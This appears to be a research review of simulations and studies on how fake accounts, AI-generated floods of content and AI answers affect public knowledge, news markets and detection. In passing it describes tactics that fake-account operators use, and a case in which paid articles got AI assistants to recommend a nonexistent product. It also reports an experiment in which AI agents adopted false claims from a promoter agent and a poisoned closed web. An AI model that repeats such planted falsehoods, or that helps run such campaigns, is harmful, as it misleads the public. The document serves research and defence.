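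How much a coordinated campaign should count depends on the question. If a thousand residents sign the same letter against a reservoir, a council weighing public support should count them all. But if the letter claims that the dam is unsafe, their signatures may add almost nothing to the evidence its writer had. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate both the number of distinct people and the effective number of independent sources. The letter might represent 1,000 people but only one independent source, while a thousand accounts run by one operator represent one person and one source.

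## Simulating a flood of content in a social network

In an *agent-based model*, many simulated people or accounts, called agents, follow set rules and react to one another, while the researcher records what happens to the whole group. For example, a researcher could study how several hundred coordinated accounts posting false claims affect a town's knowledge of its water supply. She would simulate the same town twice, once with the accounts and once without. She couldn't do this with a real town, because there is no identical town to compare it with and posting false claims about drinking water would be unethical. The simulation compares whole towns, so the difference includes spillover onto people who never saw the posts. The result applies to a real town only if people there behave roughly as the researcher's rules assume.

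### One step in SimSoM

SimSoM is an agent-based model of a social media platform, built at Indiana University. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) used it in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* to compare the tactics of people who run fake accounts. They started with the follower links among 10,006 real Twitter accounts that had shared news in June 2017 and followed about 180 others on average, then added about 500 fake accounts.

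Every message has a *quality*, such as its accuracy, and an *appeal*, which is how tempting it is to share. Both run from 0 to 1. Among messages from genuine accounts, quality averages 0.9, appeal averages 0.17, and the two are unrelated. Messages from fake accounts always have a quality of 0.

Each account has a feed that holds the 15 most recent messages from the accounts it follows. One time step works like this:

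1. The program picks an account.
2. Half the time, the account posts a new message. Otherwise it reshares one from its feed.
3. The message appears in the feeds of the account's followers and pushes out the oldest message there.

The chance of resharing a particular message is:

*chance = appeal × engagement × recency, divided by the sum of this product over the whole feed*

Engagement is how many times the accounts a user follows have shared the message. Recency starts at 1 and falls as the message ages, to 0.67 after one step and 0.37 after ten. Suppose, for simplicity, that a resident's feed holds only three messages.

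| Message | Appeal | Engagement | Recency | Product | Chance of resharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council's warning | 0.2 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 17% |
| Neighbour's holiday photo | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 20% |
| Fake post saying the water is safe | 0.8 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.07 | 63% |

If fake accounts shared their post 20 times instead of twice, its chance would rise to 94%. The formula does not include quality, so being true does not improve the warning's chance.

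The simulation runs until the mix of messages settles down. The researchers then calculate:

*average quality = total quality of all messages in genuine accounts' feeds / number of those messages*

They divide this by the average in the same network without fake accounts to get the *relative quality*. Since sharing ignores quality, the genuine messages in people's feeds average about 0.9 in both cases, while the fake ones count as zero. Relative quality is therefore very close to the share of feed space that genuine messages fill. At a relative quality of 50%, fake messages fill seven or eight of the 15 places in a feed.

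### Followers, volume and appeal

Truong and colleagues varied three tactics. *Infiltration* is the probability that a genuine account follows a given fake one. *Flooding* multiplies the number of times fake accounts share each message. *Deception* is the probability that a fake message has the maximum appeal of 1, which is six times the average for genuine messages.

| Tactics | Infiltration | Relative quality |
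| --- | --- | --- |
| Infiltration only | 10% | Below 50% |
| 64-fold flooding | 1% | Below 70% |
| Maximum appeal | 1% | About 70% |
| Flooding and maximum appeal | 1% | Below 70% |
| Infiltration and flooding | 10% | 40% |
| Infiltration and maximum appeal | 10% | 40% |
| All three | 10% | 30% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that infiltration does the most harm, which supports the argument that reaching people matters more than producing content. However, the table compares large amounts of each tactic rather than amounts that cost the same. At 10% infiltration, the average user follows about 50 fake accounts and 180 genuine ones. The fakes make up 22% of the accounts she follows, but their messages fill more than half of her feed because genuine users pass them on. In the flooding runs, she follows only about five fakes, less than 3% of the total, and their messages still fill over 30%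 of her feed. Generative AI makes posts almost free, while real followers still take time to win, so an operator on a fixed budget might do better by flooding.

SimSoM's flooding also differs from mass production of content. Each message can appear only once in a feed, so sharing it 64 times raises its engagement but takes up only one place. An operator with a language model could write 64 different posts and compete for every place in the feed. The nearest equivalent in SimSoM is adding fake accounts, which Truong and colleagues treat as interchangeable with increasing infiltration. But this assumes that each new account attracts as many followers as the earlier ones did.

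Fake accounts did less damage when they targeted users with many followers than when they attracted followers at random. They had the same average number of followers in both cases, so targeting crowded their messages into a few feeds, which held only 15 messages each, and left the other feeds cleaner. But this measure of damage counts every feed equally, so someone who cared mainly about what journalists and officials read might still target them.

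The simulation also records how many views each message gets, which researchers can seldom find out on real platforms. Views outnumbered reshares by roughly ten to one, but the ratio varied. When a message's reshares rose tenfold, its views rose about sixfold if it came from a fake account and less than fourfold if it came from a genuine one. Estimating views by multiplying share counts by a fixed number would therefore understate how many views the most viral messages from fake accounts received compared with those from genuine accounts.

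### When the assumptions change

Using an earlier version of the model, Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) found in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* that quality dropped abruptly once genuine users followed 1% or more of the fake accounts. The loss was milder in the 2024 version, where 1% infiltration left relative quality at about 70% even when every fake message had maximum appeal. The 2019 network was artificial, and its genuine messages were appealing in proportion to their quality, so users did favour good ones. In that model, targeting popular users was slightly more harmful than random targeting at low infiltration, but less harmful at high infiltration.

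Infiltration did the most damage in both versions, which makes that finding more credible. The 1% threshold did not hold after the changes, so a platform that had set an alarm at that level would have been relying on a detail of one model.

In 2017, Qiu and colleagues, a team that included some of the same researchers, reported a simulation in *Nature Human Behaviour* suggesting that limited attention and information overload could explain why low-quality information spreads as widely as high-quality information. They retracted the paper on 7 January 2019. According to an editor's note now attached to Akpan's (2017) news report on the paper, *Study retracted*, the team cited a software bug and a discrepancy in their modelling. Lou and colleagues explain that the model cannot make good and bad messages equally popular unless it includes fake accounts. A few are enough, and with more of them,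 or more deceptive ones, bad messages become more popular than good ones.

Lou and colleagues could match their simulation both to studies that found false news spreading as widely as true news and to studies that found it spreading further. Because the simulation could fit either finding, the match is weaker evidence. It shows that fake accounts could produce either pattern, but not that they did so on Twitter. A simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern. To show that the mechanism is at work in a real population, researchers have to test predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

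### A simulator fitted to real data

Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, fitted an extended SimSoM to 819,952 posts and retweets about COVID-19 vaccines by 74,234 users of Italian-language Twitter, covering about 306 days from December 2020. They scored each item by the reliability of the website it linked to, so a misleading headline from a respected newspaper would count as high quality. Yet such headlines did most of the estimated damage on Facebook.

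New posts made up 57.7% of activity in the simulation and 54.7% in the real data, and activity in the simulation was almost as concentrated among a few users as in the data. But the median delay before someone first reshared a post was 4.9 hours in the simulation and about six minutes in reality. The simulator also has no outside events, so it could not reproduce surges such as the one around the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021. These gaps matter little for monthly averages, but they would matter a great deal for an emergency such as a contaminated water supply, where most of the harm could happen in an afternoon.

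In a harder test, the researchers used four methods to rank the worst spreaders of low-quality content. For each ranking, they deleted the top users one by one from both the real record and the simulated ones, and measured how much low-quality resharing remained. The real and simulated curves matched closely for all four methods. This is better evidence for the simulator than the match in activity, because the simulator had not been fitted to these curves.

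They then tested what would happen if a platform banned the worst spreaders while everyone else stayed active. In 30 simulated networks of 50,000 accounts, they banned the five top-ranked users on day 186. For comparison, they took the same networks without a ban and deleted those five users' later activity. With the best ranking method, deletion cut the daily share of low-quality content by 7.5 percentage points and the ban cut it by 5.9. About a fifth of the expected gain disappeared because the remaining users reshared other low-quality sources. With the next-best method, the reductions were 7.4 points for deletion and 6.6 for the ban, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The other two methods barely reduced low-quality content either way.

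The same displacement problem applies to estimates of harm. If someone deleted all the AI-generated posts from a platform's records and counted the improvement as the harm those posts had done, they would probably overstate it, because other poor content would have replaced some of the posts.

Neither check against real data involved a real ban. Deleting people from a finished record can confirm that the simulator concentrates influence in the right places, but not that it correctly predicts how the remaining users react, which is the new finding. Verdolotti and colleagues describe the deletion estimate as an upper limit on what a ban can achieve. That holds in their simulation, where bans deter nobody. A real ban could achieve more than the estimate if it frightened other spreaders into posting less, and would achieve less if the banned users came back under new names. A stricter test would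 fit the simulator to data from before a real ban, publish its forecast, and compare the forecast with what happened.

### From feeds to beliefs

SimSoM simulates what agents see in their feeds, but not what they believe. If half of a user's feed is fake, relative quality is 50% whether she believes all the fake content or skips it. Schroeder and colleagues note that field experiments on information operations find modest shifts in attitudes, if any, so a fall in feed quality can't be converted directly into a fall in the accuracy of people's beliefs. The two are easy to confuse. In Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026), a researcher describes a simulation in which infiltration was by far the most effective tactic, then says that AI swarms inside a group can create an illusion of broad agreement. That may well be true, but Truong and colleagues say they modelled only the loss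 of quality, not the formation of a consensus.

*Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik and colleagues, 2026) simulates fifty agents that gossip about how honest each of them is. Each agent's actual honesty is fixed, from 0% for one that always lies to 100% for one that never lies, so the agents' beliefs can be compared with the truth. Listeners judge how credible a message is from the speaker's reputation and how surprising the message is, then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. One lie in ten comes with a visible giveaway, like a blush.

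The researchers replaced the most dishonest agent with a propagandist, which praised itself to large audiences and privately flattered agents it thought were dishonest, who then spoke well of it to others. The ordinary agents mostly discussed whoever they had already heard most about in one condition, and picked a topic at random in the other. The researchers ran each combination of condition and network 100 times, with 300 rounds per run. The table shows the propagandist's average final reputation for honesty, where the correct value is 0.

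| Network | Familiar topics | Random topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small-world (close groups with some links between them) | Often above 0.95, commonly above 0.6 | About 0.1 |
| Dense (anyone talks to anyone) | Mostly 0.5 to 0.95 | About 0.1 |
| Ring (agents talk mainly to near neighbours) | Sometimes near 1, often below 0.2 | About 0.2 |

In small-world networks, the propagandist's reputation fell even when only a quarter of the agents chose topics at random, and it fell somewhat among the other agents too. Kainz and colleagues conclude that people can protect themselves and one another by spreading their attention over more topics.

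That advice needs more evidence before it is applied to real readers. In this model every topic is also a speaker, so agents who discuss more topics learn whose word to trust. A real person doesn't learn which vaccine sources are honest by also reading about football. Repeated listening also exposes a liar in the model, since anyone who hears 20 lies has an 88% chance of noticing at least one giveaway. AI-generated posts offer no signal that reliable. The model also doesn't test an increase in the number of messages. Its propagandist, which Kainz and colleagues present as a model of mass propaganda, dominates attention but starts one conversation per round, like every other agent.

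The simulation's results are more useful as a warning about measurement. In dense networks, agents could settle on a high opinion of the propagandist while their views were stable and polarisation was low. An evaluator who treated stability and agreement as signs of a healthy public would have rated those networks highly.

### Language models as simulated people

The rules in these models are much simpler than human judgment, so some researchers now use language models to simulate the people. Each language model receives a persona, reads posts from the other agents, revises its opinion and writes posts. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested how the language models revise opinions by comparing each simulated person with a real one.

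The researchers asked 391 people in the UK to rate, on a five-point scale, their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. The participants then read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated their agreement again. Six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had to predict each participant's second rating from the first rating, the same comments, and the participant's familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores.

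The predictions were wrong by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average. For five of the six models, the errors were not significantly skewed in either direction. But all six produced a different spread of opinions from that of real people, mostly by giving too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real people, and by smaller amounts. The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were barely correlated with the participants' rankings.

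The models did much worse without the first rating. When they had to infer it from the rest of the profile, all six got the spread of initial opinions wrong, and their predictions of the final opinions were also biased. Demographic and personality details, which many simulations use to make agents lifelike, did not consistently help.

This is a serious problem for simulations that run for many rounds. Even if every agent begins with a real person's opinion, each later round starts from opinions that a language model produced. Pohl and colleagues expect the errors to build up, which they call *simulation drift*. Suppose that in each round 5% of the agents who still hold strong views wrongly become moderate. After 20 rounds, 36% of the agents who began with strong views would still hold them, and a researcher might attribute the change to whatever policy she was testing. Comparing runs with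 and without a flood would remove some of this error, because both would drift. The comparison would not correct for agents responding to the flood more readily than people do, or to different posts, if that happened.

Pohl and colleagues tested a single round, so drift is still an untested prediction. Later models may do better, though the newer models in this test were not consistently more accurate. The topics were also matters of opinion, so the test doesn't show how well language models would imitate people's judgments of whether a claim is true. For now, researchers can use a population of language models to find errors in an experiment's design before they recruit people, but not to estimate how many people a flood would mislead.

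### AI agents that read and write the web

A simulation of AI agents, which increasingly search for and publish information, doesn't need language models to stand in for people. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from China in which paid services published large numbers of articles online about a nonexistent smart wristband. Several AI assistants then recommended it.

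To study this under controlled conditions, the researchers built a closed web with 1,618 background pages and wrote 540 false claims about invented things. In the main experiment, one agent promoted a claim and five "honest" agents were not told to favour it. In each of ten rounds, every honest agent searched the web, saw the top three results, read messages from its neighbours, and then accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain. It then updated a private memory and, if it had accepted the claim, published a supporting article that other agents could find in the next round.

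The table gives the share of honest agents that accepted the false claims, for six of the ten models tested.

| Model | Asked directly | After ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |

Qwen3-32B accepted none of the claims when asked directly but nearly all of them in the network, so testing a model with isolated questions is a poor way to predict how it will behave among other agents. It was also easier to mislead than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

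Yu and colleagues then varied the number of agents promoting the claim, which comes close to testing the effect of volume. With five honest agents, going from one promoting agent to five raised acceptance only from 84.4% to 88.5%, so the first agent caused most of the damage. These results fall on the flat part of a dose-response curve. Finding the steep part would require smaller doses, such as a single article that the search engine ranks low.

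Stopping the promoter after round five changed acceptance of the claim among the two small models tested by less than one percentage point by round ten. Acceptance also stayed high when honest agents never published anything, so the claim could spread without their articles. Reminding agents to think independently reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 79.7%, and labelling the background pages as official made almost no difference. Adding articles that refuted the claim lowered acceptance to 57.1%, and sending a correction to every agent lowered it to 27.8%.

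These rates probably overstate the danger for well-covered subjects. The researchers in effect built 540 data voids, because the background pages did not mention the invented things. Before the refutations, an agent could find support for the claim but nothing against it. Researchers could use the same closed web to measure how much reliable coverage it takes to protect agents, by varying the number of accurate pages along with the number of false ones.

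### Outputs that could serve as metrics now

The acceptance test is the closest to being ready for use, because its subjects are the systems a developer wants to evaluate and nothing leaves the closed web. However, all 540 claims were false, so an agent that rejected everything would get a perfect score. A developer should therefore test true and false claims together and report d′ and c before the source withdraws, after it withdraws, and after a correction.

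Other outputs can be used more narrowly.

| Output | Reasonable use now | What it can't provide yet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of feed space held by fake accounts | Comparing tactics or feed designs within one simulator, over a range of assumptions | A forecast for a real platform |
| Views per reshare | Checking whether share counts hide differences in exposure | A conversion rate for real platforms |
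| Low-quality content that others replace after a ban | Testing how far deletion from past records might overstate a ban's benefit | The size of the effect in practice |
| Accuracy of simulated people's beliefs | Finding mechanisms worth testing on people | An estimate of how many people a flood would mislead |

For the first three rows, researchers should publish the range of results they get when they change the network, the feed rules and the link between quality and appeal. The 1% threshold in the 2019 model would have looked much less reliable beside a second run with different assumptions. Addressing the last row requires experiments on real feeds, with human participants and questions that have known answers.

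## Modelling the market for reliable information

In SimSoM, genuine accounts keep posting at the same average quality however many fake ones surround them, but real people might not. Careful work takes time and money, and its producers need someone to recognise its quality and pay for it. Economists have modelled how easily produced text could weaken that reward, and the best-documented case is job applications.

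### What a tailored application used to show

A *costly signal* is an action that reveals something about a person because people of another kind would not find it worth the cost. The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, using education as his example. A signal separates good senders from poor ones when:

*cost to a good sender < gain from being believed < cost to a poor sender*

Suppose a skilled programmer can write a convincing, tailored application in two minutes, while an unskilled one would need ten. If each would spend up to five minutes to be seen as skilled, only the skilled one will write the application. Employers can then rely on tailoring as a sign of skill, even if the text contains nothing they need to know. Once AI can write the application in ten seconds, both programmers will send one, and employers can no longer use tailoring to tell them apart.

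Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured this change on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. In April 2023 the site added a tool that writes a proposal with one click. The researchers could see who had used it, but employers could not.

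To measure the signal, they had a language model grade each proposal on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the writer had read the details of the job, and counted double. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English. A near-copy of the same worker's other proposals scored zero for tailoring. The scale ran from 0 to 18. They measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, this averaged less than a minute and a half, so even a little effort had been enough to make the signal useful.

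They then estimated how the score and the price each affected demand for an applicant, allowing for reputation, country and time of arrival. Dividing one effect by the other puts a dollar value on the signal:

*value of one point = effect of one extra point / effect of a one-dollar lower price*

| | Before ChatGPT | From 26 March 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the site's AI tool) |
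| Value of one extra point | $9.20 | $3.30 |
| Value of one standard deviation | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in a hired worker's chance of a five-star job, per point | +1.7 percentage points | None |

Proposal scores varied more than before, but a higher score no longer indicated more effort. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal got a higher score, but among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored lower. Effort still predicted a five-star job in 2024, but employers could no longer judge it from the proposals.

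### Weaker sorting without deception

Several things changed between the two periods, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of losing the signal. Applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and AI may also have changed the jobs or how well people did them. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT, so they could remove the signal and hold everything else constant.

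Each worker in the model has an ability and a personal cost of doing the job. She chooses a price and how much effort to put into her proposal, and effort costs able workers less. More effort raises her score, with some luck. The employer sees her price, score and profile, and hires the applicant with the highest expected value, provided it beats hiring nobody:

*value to employer = value of profile + (β × expected ability) − (α × price) + chance*

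Here β is the weight employers put on ability and α is the weight they put on price. The researchers could not observe ability, so they inferred it from behaviour. They first estimated how much extra effort improved a worker's chance of being hired. A worker who keeps writing after most others would have stopped must find the work easy, which in this model means she has high ability.

By this measure, employers would pay $52 more for a worker whose ability was one standard deviation higher. The score was a fairly good guide to ability, with a correlation of 0.55, while workers' profiles explained only about 3% of the variation. More able workers also tended to have higher costs (a correlation of 0.19), which made it harder for them to compete on price.

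The researchers then simulated a market where writing is free and employers ignore proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Hiring fell most, by 24%, for able workers with the highest costs. The average winning price dropped by 5%.

Nobody in this simulation holds a false belief. Employers know that proposals have become worthless, and they judge applicants correctly on what they can still see. A test of discernment or calibration would not detect any harm. The harm is to *sorting*, the link between how good someone's work is and whether anyone chooses it. An evaluator could measure sorting in news by having checkers grade a sample of outlets for accuracy and tracking whether the more accurate ones still attract more readers and income.

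The combined surplus fell by only 1%. Workers were 4% worse off, but employers gained slightly because lower prices made up for less able workers. The simulation may overstate the change, since real employers in 2024 still paid something for a better proposal and could replace the lost signal with a short paid trial. The measure of ability is also questionable, because it would underrate an excellent programmer who hates writing applications.

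The loss could be larger for public information. More capable freelancers lost work partly because they charged more, and the difference in cost between careful reporting and careless copying is probably much wider. But Galdin and Silbert expect AI to help where writers want to inform rather than impress, such as when an employer uses it to describe a job more clearly.

### Peterson's model of narrowing knowledge

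That simulation kept the freelancers' abilities fixed. Other models cover how knowledge itself changes when asking an AI becomes easier than finding out by other means. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) describes a gradual narrowing of what people know. Its model represents knowledge as a distribution, with common ideas in the centre and rare ones in the tails. Each person pays either full price for a sample from the whole distribution or a lower price for an AI sample from near the centre. What people learn becomes public knowledge, and later generations start from that narrower range.

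A medical example shows why rare knowledge is easily lost. Imagine 100 doctors who each learn one fact about a disease, where 5% of the facts concern its rare forms. If all of them learn from the full literature, the chance that at least one learns something about a rare form is 99%. If 95 of them rely on an AI that describes only the common forms, the chance falls to 23%, even though everything the AI tells them is true.

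In Peterson's default simulation, a 20% discount on AI content left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount. Public knowledge declines in the model only if AI is so cheap, and people value rare knowledge so little, that too few of them keep looking for it. The result depends on the assumption that AI answers come from the centre of the distribution of knowledge. As Peterson points out, people can choose to look elsewhere. The narrowing may stop if they notice that rare knowledge has become valuable.

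Counting AI-written pages would be a poor way to measure this narrowing. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then writes an article about them herself. A detector would correctly classify her text as human-written, even though the list came from the model.

### Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model of lost effort

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which accurate advice can also do damage. The model distinguishes *general knowledge*, such as how a disease works, from *context-specific knowledge*, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a hard case gains both. The context-specific knowledge helps her patient, but most of the benefit of the general knowledge goes to other doctors, so she ignores that benefit when deciding how hard to work. In the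 main model, AI supplies only advice about the particular case, and better advice gives her less reason to work the case out herself.

The stock of general knowledge is the precision of the community's best estimate of how things stand. It grows with people's contributions and loses value as the world changes:

*1 / next stock = 1 / (current stock + contributions) + rate of change*

If the stock of general knowledge is 5, contributions are 5 and the rate of change is 0.1, the next stock is also 5. If AI halves contributions to 2.5, the stock falls to 4.3 in the next period and would eventually settle at 3.9 if contributions stayed at 2.5. But contributions keep falling, because a smaller stock makes effort less rewarding. For example, knowing a patient's symptoms is of little use to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease. Doctors therefore put in less effort, and the stock falls further.

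Whether the decline stops depends on the *elasticity* of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below 4, the stock of knowledge settles at a lower level, but above 4 it can shrink to nothing.

The elasticity threshold of 4 comes from how people respond when very little knowledge is left. Halving a tiny stock reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people halve their effort, and the remaining effort is more than enough to maintain the smaller stock. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, and the stock keeps shrinking. When the elasticity is above 4, a society with moderately accurate AI can still keep its knowledge if it starts with enough, but once the AI passes a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses from any starting point.

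Welfare in the model therefore rises with AI accuracy up to a point and then falls. For the high-elasticity case, Acemoglu and colleagues derive the drastic remedy of suspending AI recommendations until knowledge recovers, then permanently adding noise to limit their accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people learn would help at any level of AI accuracy.

The complete collapse of general knowledge depends on the assumption that AI adds none of its own. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI make discoveries, some knowledge always survived, though more accurate AI advice still reduced it. They accept that AI already produces new knowledge where a computer can check the answer, as in formal proofs. Their main model is more relevant to fields where checking is slow or expensive.

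*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the result depends. It cites a fall of about a quarter in questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. That fall would fit an elasticity of 4 if the reward for posting had dropped by 7%, or 1 if it had dropped by 25%. The paper adds that programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats, or may be using the time they save on harder problems that add to public knowledge. *Your LLM needs a grandmother* (Robbins) criticises the model for leaving out overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its results on stability.

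In this model, AI can become more accurate before knowledge collapses if people can learn more from one another. No one in the model publishes junk, but if generated text filled the forums and archives where people share what they learn, collapse could begin at a lower level of AI accuracy. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) models such an archive and finds that stricter admission rules prevent most paths to collapse. In practice, though, the overloaded reviewers described earlier would have to enforce those rules.

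### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

These models leave out the possibility that readers who discover how hard it is to spot a fake might value a reliable source more. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper that employs one of the researchers.

In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two quizzes, assigned at random. One group saw three pairs of pictures, had to say which were AI-generated, and got 28% right. The control group had to say in which countries real pictures had been taken, and got 88% right.

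The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It lowered trust in every outlet and platform the researchers asked about, though trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by only about 0.02 points from an average of 2.9 out of 3. Even so, among readers whose activity the researchers could track, daily visits to the newspaper rose by 2.5% over the next three days compared with the control group. Five months later, the share of readers who still subscribed was about 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI-quiz group than in the control group, and roughly a third fewer had cancelled.

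This is good evidence that trust and readership can move in opposite directions, but weaker evidence that a flood of fakes would help newspapers. About 94% of the participants already subscribed, and only heavy readers visited more often. The effect on visits was no longer clear after the fifth day. The treatment group said they would pay no more for news than the control group did. The quiz raised awareness of fakes without changing how many fakes people encountered, and it may have reminded readers that the newspaper checks its pictures. A follow-up survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust.

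### When reliable outlets gain and when they can't

In Campante and colleagues' explanation, readers want accurate information, and AI adds errors to every source. If AI adds equally many errors everywhere, demand for good outlets falls. But if an outlet can keep enough of the new errors out, demand for it can rise even though readers trust it less than before.

The table illustrates this with invented scores for average error, where "no news" means the reader simply guesses.

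| | Newspaper | Free feed | No news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| AI adds 3 to both sources | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Newspaper keeps out two-thirds of the new errors | 2 | 7 | 9 |

In the last row, the newspaper is less accurate than before, but its advantage over the feed has grown from 3 points to 5, so someone choosing between the two has more reason to subscribe to the newspaper. The newspaper's advantage over no news has shrunk from 8 points to 7, which gives someone already tempted to give up on news slightly more reason to do so. Most readers in the experiment were choosing between the newspaper and the feed.

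Readers must also know which outlets keep errors out. An old newspaper's name can still signal reliability, because its reputation took decades to build and a fake site can't create one like it overnight. A new local website has no such signal, even if its reports are accurate.

Even a trusted outlet needs income to pay for checking. Online news depends heavily on advertising, and AI tools can answer readers' questions from journalists' work without sending anyone to the page where the advertisements are, as *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* points out. An outlet gains overall only if:

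*extra subscription income > lost advertising income + extra cost of checking*

Suppose a newspaper costs €10 million a year to run and earns €5 million from subscriptions and €6 million from advertising. Growing distrust of other sources raises its subscription income by 10%, but AI answers cut its advertising income by a third. It now earns €9.5 million and loses money, even though readers value it more. If it dismisses fact-checkers to cover the gap, it also loses the advantage that attracted the new subscribers.

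Publishers may also lose subscription revenue. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) models publishers competing with an AI that combines their content into answers. As the AI improves, publishers first cut prices for the readers their content suits best. Eventually they can't keep the readers it suits least, even by offering it for free.

Payments from AI companies could replace some of the lost income. But Gorchinskaya, a media consultant, argues in the essay *Your AI butler will serve you “factslop”* that these deals mostly go to the largest publishers. She recently judged grant applications from about six dozen small and medium-sized outlets, and found that none had plans for AI beyond basic use in the newsroom. Her forecast that many information providers will collapse is speculative, but small outlets do have fewer subscribers to share the cost of checking facts.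 National newspapers could therefore gain readers while some towns lose the only reporter who would check a local story, such as whether the water is contaminated.

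## Measuring the real information environment

Simulations and market models can show how generated content might affect public knowledge, but measuring its real effect requires data from the places where people get their information. Until recently, researchers had very little. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie, reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on how generative AI might harm the information environment. Just over a third warned that generative AI would undermine democratic decisions, but only nine claimed to measure any impact. All nine were one-off laboratory studies that tested, for example, whether people could recognise AI content or whether it affected their memory.

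Lai and colleagues also held a workshop for 16 investigators and researchers, who settled on four questions that a study of real-world change has to answer:

- How will it detect AI-generated content?
- What is the baseline, meaning the situation before the change?
- Is the system fairly controlled, like a court, or sprawling, like a democracy?
- What else influences the outcome, and how will the study allow for it?

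Hospitals are among the easier places to study because they can record when doctors use AI and already keep records of how patients fare. Hurricane evacuations are much harder to study. Researchers can count who left and who stayed, but it is difficult to attribute anyone's choice to a fake post, because people also stay when the evacuation order never reached them or when they can't afford to leave.

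Web archives keep old copies of public pages, so researchers can reconstruct a baseline years later, but they still have to work out which pages AI wrote.

### How detector errors distort a count

An AI detector is a program that judges whether a machine wrote a text. Its *sensitivity* is the share of AI texts it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of human texts it flags by mistake. If researchers know both, they can correct a count with the Rogan–Gladen adjustment:

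*true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)*

Suppose a detector flags 20% of pages and has a sensitivity of 70%. The true share of AI pages is 23% if the detector's false-positive rate is 5%, but only 9% if that rate is 15%.

Researchers can measure a detector's false positives by running it on text from before capable language models existed. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) did this with computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. One detection method attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to AI. Without a correction, the method would have made AI-generated text seem more common in reviews than in other papers, even in years when AI wrote almost none of either.

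The pre-AI text used to check a detector's error rate also has to resemble the text the detector will be used on. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a detector called Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard test set. On real web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, apparently because of site templates.

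Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the web pages that AI wrote. Researchers instead use collections of texts with known origins, which can make a detector seem more sensitive than it is. When Visokay and colleagues left out texts related to Open Pangram's own training data, its sensitivity to fully AI-generated English fell from 90% to 73%.

Text that people and AI wrote together also complicates measurement. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports tests of two commercial detectors on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely mislabelled an essay as "AI", but false positives were more common when the researchers also counted essays labelled "mixed".

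### The Internet Archive study

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, drew 33 monthly samples of new web pages from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, took no more than one from each site, and used the earliest archived copy. They kept the longest paragraph from each page, but discarded it if it had fewer than 100 words or was not in English.

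Researchers compared four detectors and chose Pangram v3, a commercial one that labels text as AI-generated, AI-assisted or human-written. By the first half of 2025, Pangram classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from about zero before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

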